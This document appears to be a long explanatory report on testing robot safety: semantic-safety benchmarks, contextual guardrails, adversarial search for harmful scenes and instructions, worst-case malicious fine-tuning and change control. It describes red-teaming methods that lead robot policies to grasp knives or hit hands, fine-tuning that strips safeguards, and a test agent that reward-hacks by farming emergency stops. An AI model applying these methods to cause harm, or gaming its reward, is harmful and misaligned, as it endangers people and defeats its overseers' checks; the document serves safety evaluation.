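*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic safety" for the many common-sense constraints that nobody can list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and keeping a wine glass upright. The team, at Google DeepMind, built a benchmark called ASIMOV to measure whether models understand such hazards.

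Staging thousands of such scenes would be dangerous, so the team generated them. It started with ordinary images from robots and from people wearing cameras. A model that handles images and text proposed a way to make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator drew the change. The first model then wrote several contexts and a set of instructions for each. Cutting a table leg with a chainsaw is fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table. Another part of the benchmark consists of text scenarios based on hospital injury reports, and a third consists of dilemmas, some of them from science fiction.

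The model under test had to decide whether each instruction was undesirable. The full collection has about 514,000 situations and 2.9 million instructions, but nearly all are training data. The test portion has 310 situations and 2,273 instructions, and people supplied 1,140 labels for it.

Sermanet and colleagues also tested "constitutions", lists of written rules placed in the model's prompt. Software generated the rules from the same kinds of scenes, then amended them to handle exceptions. Amending one constitution raised agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best generated constitution reached 84.3%, higher than with human-written rules or no rules.

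At 84.3% agreement, roughly one answer in six was still wrong. The result may also overstate how good the generated rules are, because the same process produced both the rules and the questions. The team measured desirability, which includes people's preferences, so some of the disagreements would not have led to an injury.

A later version, ASIMOV-2.0, tests models on more than judging instructions. Jindal and colleagues built it from 319 text scenarios based on US emergency-department reports, 287 short generated videos, and 164 images paired with physical restrictions. In September 2025, three leading models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) identified the most likely type of injury in the text scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. The best score for judging how an action would change the risk was only 74%. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower on video than on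 text.

The models did worse with physical restrictions. A model might be told that its robot cannot lift more than 20 kg, then asked to point to everything in an image that the robot could safely pick up. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of responses included a forbidden object. The models could recognize many general dangers but did not reliably account for the limits of the robot they were supposed to control.

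Newer models do much better. In July 2026, DeepMind published scores, which Utomo reproduces, for two related tests. One covers obeying physical safety instructions and the other detecting people within a metre.

| Model | Safety instructions | People within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
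| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026) | 97.9% | 93.0% |

DeepMind had also described the April model as its safest for robotics when it came out. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reported that DeepMind's robotics models perceived injury risks better than a general Gemini model, by 6% in text and 10% in video. The July scores measure different things, so they don't necessarily contradict those claims, but a buyer could easily have missed how weak the April model was at obeying restrictions. A score of 93.0% for detecting people is impressive for a general-purpose model, but it means an error in about one case in 14, which is far too many for a device that is supposed to stop a robot every time.

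The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing control of a robot. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether a model refuses tasks that break a restriction, triggers a protective stop when a person comes too close or the hardware fails, holds back tasks the robot probably can't do, and asks for human help when an instruction is unclear. This is the right direction, because Grover's arm did things the same model would have refused if asked.

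### A guardrail for places

Some guardrails are now designed to combine common sense with the mathematics of a safety filter. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system for mobile robots in which a vision-language model uses the camera image to write rules for the scene. Each rule combines an object with one of four relations: on, near, around or between. For a wet-floor sign in an office, the model might mark the area around the sign as unsafe and the rest of the floor as safe.

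A second model finds those objects in the image, and the system projects the safe and unsafe areas onto a map of small squares. For each square, it calculates the share of observations that were safe. If the designer sets the threshold at 0.7, the robot may enter a square where eight out of ten observations were safe. The barrier function h is the distance to the nearest edge of the safe area, and a filter like the one above corrects the robot's movement.

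Ravichandran and colleagues report that CORE prevented unsafe plans nearly five times as often as systems without contextual reasoning. Wizwand's results listing, *Robot Navigation Safety on NVIDIA Isaac Sim*, gives task success rates in simulation of 95% for CORE, 55% for a version without context and 98.3% for one given the true context. The filter's enforcement caused none of CORE's failures. Tsai and colleagues note a similar pattern in 30 trials on a real four-legged robot, where the remaining failures came from misreading the situation or drawing the boundary in the wrong place.

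So the fixed mathematics worked, but the learned part did not always supply the right boundaries. The guarantee also depends on the learned part. It assumes that the robot will never already be somewhere unsafe when CORE identifies the danger, so the model must recognise each danger before the robot gets there. Because the model sometimes won't, Ravichandran and colleagues calculate a probability of staying safe across many surroundings, setting aside a small share in which the model cannot detect the danger. This is a sensible way to estimate average risk, but a worst-case test is meant to find exactly the surroundings that were set aside. For example, a robot could be safe in 98 buildings out of 100 and drive past the same unfamiliar warning sign every day in the other two.

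CORE also covers only hazards tied to a location. None of its four relations can express "do not mix these" or "do not give this to a baby". Tsai and colleagues describe another filter, for a robot arm, that blocked a metal cup from going into a microwave and a spray can from going onto a stove. That filter comes closer to handling the bleach problem, but it still protects only against relationships that its rules capture.

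The basic difficulty, according to Sinha and colleagues, is that a guardrail for a generalist robot may need safety knowledge as broad as the robot's own abilities. Fixed limits were appealing because engineers could prove that a simple limit worked without having to analyse the complicated learned policy. A semantic guardrail is complicated too, so testers have to examine it much as they would the policy.

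A guardrail can still make testing easier. A maker can freeze it while the policy keeps learning, and a yes-or-no verdict is easier to score than a movement. Grover's check would lose part of this advantage in a robot whose model keeps changing, since the same update could alter both the model's actions and its verdicts.

### What the limits cost

If a worker is always half a metre from the example robot's path, speed-and-separation monitoring limits the robot to 0.17 m/s, and a 20-metre trip that should take 40 seconds takes almost two minutes. A maker may accept the delay or move the benches. If the robot is so slow that staff carry the boxes themselves, someone will eventually look for a way to turn the monitoring off.

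Semantic guardrails make a robot less useful when they raise false alarms. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), which proposes an earlier guardrail called RoboGuard, requires that a guardrail not reduce what the robot can do in ordinary use. Grover's check met this requirement on 15 harmless instructions, but again the sample is so small that the true error rate could be nearly one in five. At that rate, a household that gave 50 instructions a day would see about ten wrong refusals, and few owners would put up with that. CORE seems to reduce usefulness less, since it came within a few percentage points of the version that received the true context.

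### Which robots can rely on limits?

Fixed limits on speed, force, space or energy can replace tests of a robot's learned part if they prevent every hazard left on its list and still let it do its job. This is true of a welding arm in a locked cage. It is also true of a floor-cleaning robot with weak motors and plain water in its tank, provided it can't reach the stairs.

With some redesign, the box-carrying robot could rely on fixed limits for safety. It would need a separate speed limiter, scanners on all sides, a gripper that holds only boxes, and a network account that cannot open doors or signal to other machines. The boxes would have to be sealed and harmless, so that it didn't matter much where the robot left them. Under EU machinery law, machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within a defined task and movement space, which this robot could easily do. The maker would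 then not need to restrict what the policy learned about carrying boxes. It would still test the policy, but mainly to find out how well the robot did the work.

A robot that cooks, cleans with chemicals, gives out medicine or looks after children cannot meet the first condition. Limits are still worth fitting, because they reduce the harm from a collision and remove whole groups of hazards from the tests. But most of the ways such a robot could poison, burn or endanger someone involve ordinary movements at ordinary speeds, which the limits allow, so its maker still has to find out whether the policy will cause such harm.

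## How do testers search for harmful behaviour within the limits?

Ordinary trials are a slow way to find out whether a policy will cause harm within its fixed limits, because the harm may occur only when a particular person stands in a particular place. Testers can instead use a program to search for such situations, usually in simulation, where nobody gets hurt.

### Falsification

Falsification is an automated search for a situation in which the robot breaks a stated safety rule. Verification tries to prove that no such situation exists. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, notes that each problem is the logical negation of the other, but falsification is easier because one counterexample is enough. It also needs fewer assumptions about the robot and its neural network, so testers can use it on policies that are too large to verify.

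Testers first turn the safety rule into a number. Suppose the box-carrying robot must stay at least 0.3 metres from people whenever it moves. If d(t) is the distance to the nearest person at time t, the score for one run is

score = min over t of (d(t) − 0.3)

where t covers only the moments when some part of the robot is moving. The score is negative if the robot broke the rule. A plain pass or fail would be less useful, because a run that missed somebody by a centimetre and a run that missed by two metres would look the same, and the search would have no hint about where to look next.

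Testers then choose what the search may change, such as when a worker steps into the aisle and how fast they walk. The simulator runs the policy in one situation and calculates the score. An optimiser uses the result to choose the next situation to try, aiming for a lower score. Here is an invented example.

| Run | Worker steps out after | Walking speed | Closest distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
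| 1 | 2.0 s | 1.0 m/s | 1.40 m | 1.10 |
| 2 | 3.0 s | 1.0 m/s | 0.75 m | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.0 s | 1.4 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3.4 s | 1.4 m/s | 0.22 m | −0.08 |

Real searches vary many more things and need hundreds or thousands of runs. A common optimiser, CMA-ES, draws a batch of random situations around its current estimate of the worst one, then moves that estimate towards the situations where the robot scored worst. Testers can use it without knowing how the policy works.

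Somebody still has to write the rule, but they don't have to predict how the robot will break it. The 0.3-metre rule would catch the robot that reaches across a seated worker, even though nobody had thought of that behaviour.

Some rules concern the order of events. For example, the robot must not release a full cup until the cup is resting on something. *SafeManip* (2026) checks such rules automatically in simulation and counts violations per opportunity. Of the seven policies it covers, the most capable were often the least safe by this measure. Some runs reached the goal through unsafe behaviour, and a test that checked only whether the robot reached the goal would have counted them as successes. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a similar benchmark, does not count a violation against the policy if it existed before the robot touched anything, such as a knife already hanging over the edge of a table.

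These checks are easier in a simulator, which tracks the exact position of every object. On a real robot, testers have to work out from sensor data whether the cup was resting on the table. Rules about meaning, such as not serving peanuts to somebody with an allergy, are as hard to turn into a score as to include in a reachability calculation.

### Adaptive stress testing

A search may report a collision that happens only if a worker spins around three times and walks backwards into the aisle. Adaptive stress testing deals with this by looking for the most likely path to a failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

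maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ being in E

Each s is a state of the simulation, and each a is something the surroundings do, such as a worker's next step. E is the set of failures, and P is the probability of the whole path. If one collision needs three slightly odd steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, its path has a probability of 1 in 1,000. A collision that needs a single step with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is less likely, so the search should report the three-step collision.

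*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a method in which a reinforcement learning program acts as the tester. At each step, the program chooses what the robot's surroundings do, and the robot responds in the simulator using its own policy, which stays fixed. The simulator then returns the likelihood of the program's choice and whether a failure has occurred, and these determine the program's reward.

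Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that a program rewarded for likely actions may learn to take only those actions and never find a failure. To prevent this, testers usually add a reward for getting closer to a failure, for example by reducing the distance between a car and a pedestrian. Koren and Kochenderfer used a different learning algorithm that found collisions without this extra reward.

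Adaptive stress testing suits the search for a credible worst case because it puts a number on how credible different surroundings are. But those numbers come from a model of how people move, and a model based on trained staff could make a running child seem almost impossible.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) applied the method to a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. Lee also describes a version of the method that searches for failures in one system but not in another. If a robot's maker updates it every week, testers could use this search to look directly for situations that the old policy handled safely and the new one does not.

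### A virtual worker who tries to get hit

Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020) applied the idea to industrial robots in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*. They put a virtual worker into a simulated robot cell and planted three flaws, one of them a missing piece of safety fence. The worker could make 30 combinations of walking and bending at each of eight steps, which gives about 656 billion possible sequences, but each search could try only 200. The team left out the reward for likely behaviour because it wanted to find even improbable hazards.

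In a later study, *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), Huck, Kaiser and colleagues tested a mobile robot that carries parts around a factory. Ceiling cameras tracked the robot and the worker, and a controller predicted the worker's movements and steered around them. As a backup, a laser scanner could stop the robot. They connected the real control code to a simulator and let a reinforcement learning program choose the simulated worker's turning rate and speed, up to 1.5 m/s.

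The program earned up to 1 point at each step for being near the moving robot, and 100 to 200 points for a collision, depending on how fast both were moving. A collision didn't count as unsafe if the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind, because the robot was not at fault.

The team compared two versions of the program with a worker who moved at random but avoided walls. It tested each with three starting positions and three scanner settings (no scanner, a 1.25-metre field and a 2-metre field). It ran every combination three times, for 81 test runs of up to 20,000 action sequences each.

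By the paper's count, the better version found more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 comparisons, and the other version did so in 19. In one collision, the virtual worker had learned to reach the robot through a gap between the scanner's fields. This gap was a flaw in a safety device, so this kind of search is worth running on fixed limits as well as on policies.

The advantage in variety of collisions was much smaller. The team sorted collisions into types by direction, speed and whether the scanner had triggered. Across all nine combinations of starting position and scanner, the better version found 62 of 78 possible types and random movement found 59. Once the program had learned one way to get hit, it tended to repeat it, and a tester learns little from repeats of the same collision.

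The weaker version also learned to collect points without causing a collision, a problem known as reward hacking. It received points at every step, so it would walk in front of the robot, trigger an emergency stop, step away until the robot started again, and repeat this until time ran out. This sometimes stalled the simulation, and the team had to add a rule that ended such runs early. The better version received only the highest risk score of each run, which removed the incentive to repeat the stops. It showed no reward hacking and reduced average computing time by 19% to 61%.

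Huck and colleagues caution that they tested only one robot. The robot also had a conventional controller designed by engineers, so the study shows little about learned policies. More recent searches test learned policies directly, and some are designed to avoid finding the same failure repeatedly.

### Searching for dangerous scenes

In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for places to put a dangerous object. They record where a simulated robot arm travels and grips during an ordinary task, then put something like a knife in one of those places and run the policy again. If the arm does no harm, the program moves the object about a centimetre towards the arm's path or the point where the gripper closed, and tries again, up to ten times. The instruction stays the same, and the robot can still complete the task safely.

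The team tried this on six vision-language-action models. The search triggered the intended unsafe behaviour in 64.9% of episodes for the weakest model, OpenVLA, and 95.5% for π0.5, one of the strongest. An improved version of OpenVLA completed 97.1% of ordinary tasks, up from 76.5%, but the search triggered unsafe behaviour in 90.5% of its episodes. These results agree with *SafeManip*. The reason may be that a clumsy robot often fails before it gets far enough to do harm.

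These percentages show that a tester can usually find a harmful scene close to an ordinary one. They are not accident rates, because the program put the knife exactly where it would cause trouble. When the team reran scenes on the model it had used to find them, the unsafe behaviour appeared in 46% to 71% of runs, depending on the model. A single run can easily miss the behaviour, so testers should repeat each suspicious scene several times before they dismiss it.

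*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the lack of variety that limited the factory study. Its method, Q-DEG, changes 25 numbers that describe a scene, including the positions of objects, the camera and the lamp. It sorts scenes on a grid according to the policy's internal activity when the policy first sees them. Q-DEG gives a scene more credit if it makes the policy fail in a part of the grid where the search has found few failures.

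Each method had 3,200 simulated runs to find difficult scenes. The team then measured how often π0.5 completed its task in each kind of scene.

| Scenes | Success rate of π0.5 |
|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 98.4% |
| Random changes | 77.4% |
| Search for failures only (CMA-ES) | 55.0% |
| Search for varied failures (Q-DEG) | 38.0% |

The search for failures alone kept returning to a few similar scenes. For π0.5, Q-DEG found harder and more varied scenes, probably because an unusual scene can lead the search to others.

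Q-DEG was designed to improve policies, which makes it less suitable for safety tests. It counts any failure to complete the task, harmful or not. It also gives no credit to scenes in which all four attempts fail, because these provide no successful example for retraining. A tester looking for the worst case would want to keep those scenes, provided that a better policy could have avoided the harm. Retraining raised success on similar scenes from 38.0% to 81.8%.

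### Searching for instructions

Testers can keep the scene the same and change the wording of the instructions. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, gave GPT-4o a picture of the robot's surroundings and a task, and asked for instructions that would be hard to understand. They tested the instructions in simulation, added the ones the robot failed to carry out to the prompt as examples, and asked for more. To keep the wording varied, they generated five sets each time and used the most diverse one.

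| Policy and benchmark | Original instructions | Generated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 3D-Diffuser on CALVIN | 90% | 53% |
| 3D-Diffuser on RLBench | 79% | 3% |
| OpenVLA on SimplerEnv | 76% | 30.8% |

The instructions were mostly ordinary. One policy never opened a drawer when told "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself." Karnik and colleagues found no clear pattern in the wordings that made OpenVLA fail, so an owner could not learn to avoid them. Some of the failures may be the tester's fault, though. For example, one instruction listed for the task of pushing something into a drawer only tells the robot to open the drawer.

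Failing to open a drawer is usually harmless, but the team also looked for objects knocked off the table. When a robot was asked to rotate a blue object by 10 degrees and keep it in place, it knocked objects onto the floor. A guardrail that checks instructions would have let this harmless one through. The paper shows through examples that harmless wording can lead to harm, but it doesn't report how often this happens.

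Zhao and colleagues mention a 2026 successor, Q-DIG, which applies the same search for variety to instructions. It looks for wordings that describe the task accurately but make the policy fail.

### Changing the scene without building it

Someone has to build a model of every object in a simulator. Image generators offer a shortcut. In *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a program edits photographs from the robot's cameras, for example by adding a person or turning the light blue, and then forecasts the robot's success without moving it.

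The program predicts the robot's success rate from how unfamiliar the edited pictures are to the policy. It compares the policy's internal response to each picture with the policy's responses to training pictures, and flags the picture if the difference is above a threshold. The team sets the threshold so that the share of ordinary pictures flagged should match the robot's normal failure rate, which is about 35% if the robot normally succeeds 65% of the time. If the program then flags 80 out of 100 pictures with blue light, it predicts a 20% success rate under blue light.

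Majumdar and colleagues checked the forecasts with more than 500 trials on a real arm, covering twelve changes and two policies. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height would hurt performance much more than having a person stand nearby. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%.

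This method takes little effort and helps testers decide what to test first. But it cannot detect changes that the camera doesn't show, such as a heavier box. It also assumes that harmful behaviour comes from unfamiliar scenes, so it would give no warning about a policy that has learned a harmful habit in familiar surroundings.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind run the policy inside generated video. They trained the company's Veo video model further on robot recordings. The model takes the current camera images and the robot's planned movements and generates what the cameras would show next. The policy responds to those images, and the process repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge the result.

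The team compared these judgements with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks. The generated world ranked the versions accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. It also predicted which changes would reduce performance most. For one policy, new objects were the hardest, followed by new backgrounds, while extra objects on the table mattered least.

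To look for harm, the team generated scenes in which the hazard was apparent only from the picture and the instruction together. In one, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The robot's gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still inside.

Tests like these would be hard to do safely with real people and objects. But the generated world is sometimes wrong. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. The generated world is least reliable for contact with small objects, which is a serious weakness when testing whether a robot could injure someone's fingers. Sinha and colleagues say that such models also struggle to predict events they have not seen, which may include the rare accidents that testers most want to find. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that realistic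 pictures are not enough, because the generated world must also respond correctly to the robot's actions and agree with real results.

### How much does a clean result prove?

The earlier figure of 3/n comes from a short calculation. If a robot's true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

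(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), so np is about 3, which makes 3/n the 95% upper bound on p. So 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, and showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million trials. At one minute per trial, one robot would need 5.7 years of continuous testing.

If 10,000 box-carrying robots each make 100 trips a day, a failure that occurs in one trip per million will happen about once a day. That is far too often if the failure crushes someone's hand, though nobody will mind much if it only scratches a shelf.

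One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. If the maker then changes the policy to fix the fault, testers have to start counting trials again from zero.

The bound also holds only for the mix of situations in the trials. Suppose the robot reaches across people whenever somebody is seated at the bench, and somebody is seated there in one trial out of 1,000. Then 300 trials have a 74% chance of including no seated worker, in which case the robot passes. If it goes to a workshop where everyone sits, its real failure rate could be close to 100%. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) makes the general point that conclusions from simulated tests depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent real ones.

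Falsification doesn't provide this kind of bound, because an optimiser chooses its situations instead of drawing them at random. If Q-DEG ran 3,200 times and found nothing, testers could not claim a failure rate below 0.1%. They would have good reason to think that failures were hard to find with that method, which is useful but harder to express as a number. A maker needs random trials to support claims about how often a robot fails in ordinary use, and also searches, which are better for finding out whether something terrible can happen at all. Importance sampling partly combines the two by testing dangerous situations more often and correcting the result for this, but it needs a good estimate of how common those situations are.

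To learn what the policy might become later, testers would have to train it further, perhaps with the aim of making it cause harm.

### Combining simulated and real trials

Real trials are slow, and simulated ones may be wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. They run some situations both ways and many more only in simulation. The basic estimate is

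real performance ≈ average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

with the second average taken over the situations they ran both ways. If the simulator gives an average score of 80% but the real robot does 10 points worse in the matched situations, the estimate is 70%. The method also gives a range of uncertainty that remains valid even if the simulator is poor, although the range may then be no narrower than real trials alone would give.

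The team tested the method with a real arm that picked up toy food and other objects. For one policy, the team tried 60 objects both on the real arm and in simulation, and another 700 in simulation only. The added simulations narrowed the range of uncertainty from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. By the team's measure of hardware trials saved, reaching the same precision with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort. For a second policy, the saving was just over 20%.

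The benefit depends on how well simulated and real scores agree. Their correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship, was 0.72 for the first policy and 0.59 for the second. When the team left out one of the second policy's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations no longer helped. The simulations had correctly shown that this position was difficult, but could not predict the smaller differences between the other three.

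The method helps much less with rare accidents. Badithela and colleagues estimated average performance, and the real trials limited how far extra simulations could reduce the uncertainty. Even if the method also cut the real trials needed for rare failures by 25%, which they did not test, three million trials would fall only to about 2.3 million.

### Do simulated failures happen on real robots?

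A search program exploits anything that lowers the score, whether it is a flaw in the policy or an error in the simulator. Huck and colleagues list simulator bugs as one cause of reward hacking. If a simulated gripper can pass through a cup, or an object can appear from nowhere in a generated video, the search may return many accidents that could never happen.

Tests on real robots suggest that many of the failures are genuine. Zhang and colleagues set up three tasks for real Franka arms, which succeeded more than 90% of the time under ordinary conditions. They then laid a knife on the object to be picked up, or stood cups along the arm's path. The robots grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task. Choromanski and colleagues used props to rebuild their scenes with the hand and the laptop, and the real robot behaved as it had in the predicted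 video.

Neither result shows what share of simulated failures is real. Zhang and colleagues recreated the kind of scene their search had found, but did not replay individual failures. Choromanski and colleagues do not report how many scenes they rebuilt or whether any were false alarms. A better experiment would pick 100 simulated failures at random, rebuild each one and count how many recur. Until somebody does this for a given simulator and robot, testers should treat each simulated failure as something to check.

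The objection is more serious when a test finds no failures. A false alarm may take a tester an afternoon of rebuilding the scene, but an accident that the simulator cannot represent will go unnoticed until it happens to somebody. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, notes that safety guarantees from virtual tests often fail to carry over to the real world. Catastrophic failures are particularly hard to simulate because they tend to come from combinations of what the robot perceives, how it moves and what it touches.

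Testers can check a failure safely on hardware by using a foam knife and a dummy hand, and by lowering the speed if this doesn't change what the policy does. They should also repeat the scene, since a policy may act differently each time. If the harmful behaviour occurs in half of all runs, five repetitions have a 97% chance of showing it at least once. Ten repetitions without harm are only weak evidence that the failure won't occur on hardware, so a tester who cannot reproduce a severe failure should look for a specific error in the simulator before dismissing the failure.

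## How can a test cover what a robot may learn later?

Even a thorough search of a frozen policy covers only that version. If the owner of the box-carrying robot records new demonstrations next month, nobody can test the resulting behaviour today. Testers can, however, train a copy of the policy to cause harm and see how much harm it learns to do. The maker can also restrict what later training may change, or repeat the tests after each change.

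### Training a copy to cause harm

Worst-case retraining starts with a copy of the policy in a simulator that models the robot's real body and all its fixed limits. Testers replace the usual reward with a score for harm and train the copy to raise that score. For the box-carrying robot, the score might be the energy with which anything, including a falling box, hits a person. The testers record the worst harm the copy achieves and how much training it needed to get there.

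If a separate device limits the real robot to 0.5 m/s, the empty robot can't drive into somebody with more than 7.5 joules, whatever it learns. But the copy might learn to push a box off a high shelf when somebody is kneeling below, and the falling box could carry far more energy than that. The speed limiter wouldn't prevent this, so the maker would have to add raised edges to the shelves or restrict how high the arm can reach.

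The amount of training needed to cause a harm is as useful a result as the harm itself, because it shows who could cause it. The results below for the example robot are invented, but the training amounts match those that OpenVLA and *RL Token* needed for ordinary tasks.

| Training given to the copy | Worst result in simulation | Who could do the same to a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| A new instruction only | It leaves boxes in front of a fire exit | Anyone the robot listens to |
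| 10 demonstrations | It swings its arm at head height | One member of staff, in an hour |
| 150 demonstrations | It pushes boxes off a shelf | The owner's staff, in an afternoon |
| 5 hours of practice with a reward for harm | It times the push to hit people walking past | The maker, or an intruder who controls updates |

Testing for a plain collision doesn't require retraining the robot, because a program that always commands full speed towards the nearest person does just as much damage. Retraining is worth the effort when the harm takes skill, such as getting into a medicine cupboard or using a knife.

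### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

The clearest published use of the method involves language models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied the risks of releasing the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss. Anyone can train an open-weight model further, and its maker cannot recall the copies, so the team wanted to know what somebody with bad intentions could turn gpt-oss into.

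Researchers have used a method they call malicious fine-tuning, where fine-tuning means further training of a finished model. In biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning while it could browse the web. In cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared its results with those of other models.

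The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's threshold for high capability in both fields. It may have slightly extended what open-weight models could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the state of the art. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

OpenAI had an interest in the result because it was testing its own product, so an outside team's result would be more convincing. Comparing a model with other models makes sense for dangerous knowledge, since a criminal can use the most capable model available. The comparison makes much less sense for a household robot, because a person it injures is no better off if a rival's robot could have done the same. A robot maker should therefore report the harm its robot could do, rather than how that harm compares with what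 other robots could do.

It is unclear whether any robot maker has run such a test, and one that did would have little reason to publish a bad result. Some published experiments come fairly close. Nakamura and colleagues trained a policy on demonstrations chosen to make it spill sweets, but they were testing an override, not looking for the worst behaviour the arm could learn. Huck and colleagues trained a virtual worker to get hit, but left the robot's own controller unchanged. A full worst-case test would retrain the robot's own policy towards a harmful goal, with the robot's real limits in place.

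### What a failed attempt proves

For any one kind of harm, and assuming that the simulator is accurate,

worst harm found by retraining ≤ worst harm the robot could learn ≤ worst harm its body and fixed limits allow

The worst harm that a trained copy of the robot causes is a lower bound on the worst the robot could learn, and better training can raise it. For harm that depends on speed or force, a reachability calculation can supply an upper bound. If the copy learns to hit people with 7.4 joules and the robot's limits allow 7.5, testers know almost exactly how hard a hit the robot could learn. If the copy never learns to pour solvent on a heater, although its arm could do so, testers still know very little about whether the robot could learn to.

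Training can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. Suppose that pouring the solvent takes five steps, and that the copy gets each step right by chance in 1 attempt out of 100. It would then complete all five about once in ten billion attempts. If it receives a reward only at the end, it may never get one to learn from. A person with a remote control could show it the whole sequence in a minute, so testers should use demonstrations as well as rewards.

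Testers should also train another copy on a harmless task of similar difficulty, such as pouring water into a bowl. If this copy fails too, the training method was probably too weak, and the first failure doesn't show that the robot is safe. If the copy succeeds, the robot can learn to pour, and testers should assume it can learn to pour solvent.

A maker can reasonably argue that if a determined effort to train a robot towards a harm fails, ordinary training is unlikely to produce that harm by accident. This is the best argument for the method, and it is fairly convincing for a frozen robot with infrequent updates. But it applies only to harms that somebody thought to score. Training methods also improve, and a robot sold this year may still be in use when 10 demonstrations can teach what now takes 150.

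### Can new training erase old caution?

A robot can also become more dangerous when its trainers mean well. In its simplest form, each step of training changes the weights by

new weights = old weights − η × (slope of the error on the new data)

where η sets the size of the step, and the slope shows how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The formula contains only the new data. Suppose the box-carrying robot has learned to wait while somebody's hand is on the bench, and the new demonstrations all show benches with nobody there. Nothing in the training penalises the robot for losing the habit of waiting, and the weights that produced the habit are being adjusted for something else. The robot may keep it or lose it, and its success rate on the new task won't show which.

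Language models can lose their safeguards through later training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research on why safeguards collapse after fine-tuning, on harmful training that is hard to detect, and on merged models, where one bad model can spoil the combination. This matters for vision-language-action models because robot training could remove any safeguards the original network had about knives or chemicals.

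The evidence from robot policies is less direct. In the *CriticHack* experiment, training raised both successes and wrong-object failures. In the *RedVLA* tests, the improved OpenVLA was better at ordinary tasks but did harm in more of the searched scenes. These results show that training can make a robot both more useful and less safe, but neither shows that a policy lost caution it had once learned.

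Makers could measure this directly by running the same set of hazardous scenes before and after each round of training. If a robot behaves safely in a share p of scenes before and q after, the number of scenes needed for each version is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm. To detect a fall from 99% to 95%, testers need about 280 scenes per version, which take less than five hours at a minute each. To detect a fall from 99.9% to 99.5%, they need about 2,900. Trainers can also mix old examples of cautious behaviour into each new dataset, but this mainly protects the kinds of caution they show.

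### Agreeing on changes in advance

A maker can also decide before selling a robot what may change, within what limits, and how to check each change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts such plans for medical devices and calls them predetermined change control plans. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan can update a device's AI software without a new marketing application for each change the plan covers. The guidance also sets out when a modification still needs a new submission. Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, which covers an earlier version of the guidance, that a plan should describe the intended modifications,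 the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact.

For the box-carrying robot, part of a plan might look like this.

| What may change | Limit | Check before release |
|---|---|---|
| Routes between shelves | Marked floor area only | 3,000 simulated trips without contact |
| Types of box | Flat-sided, up to 8 kg | 300 real lifts without a drop |
| Arm movements at benches | At least 0.3 m from any person | A search for violations, and a replay of all earlier failures |
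| Objects other than boxes | No change allowed | A new safety assessment |

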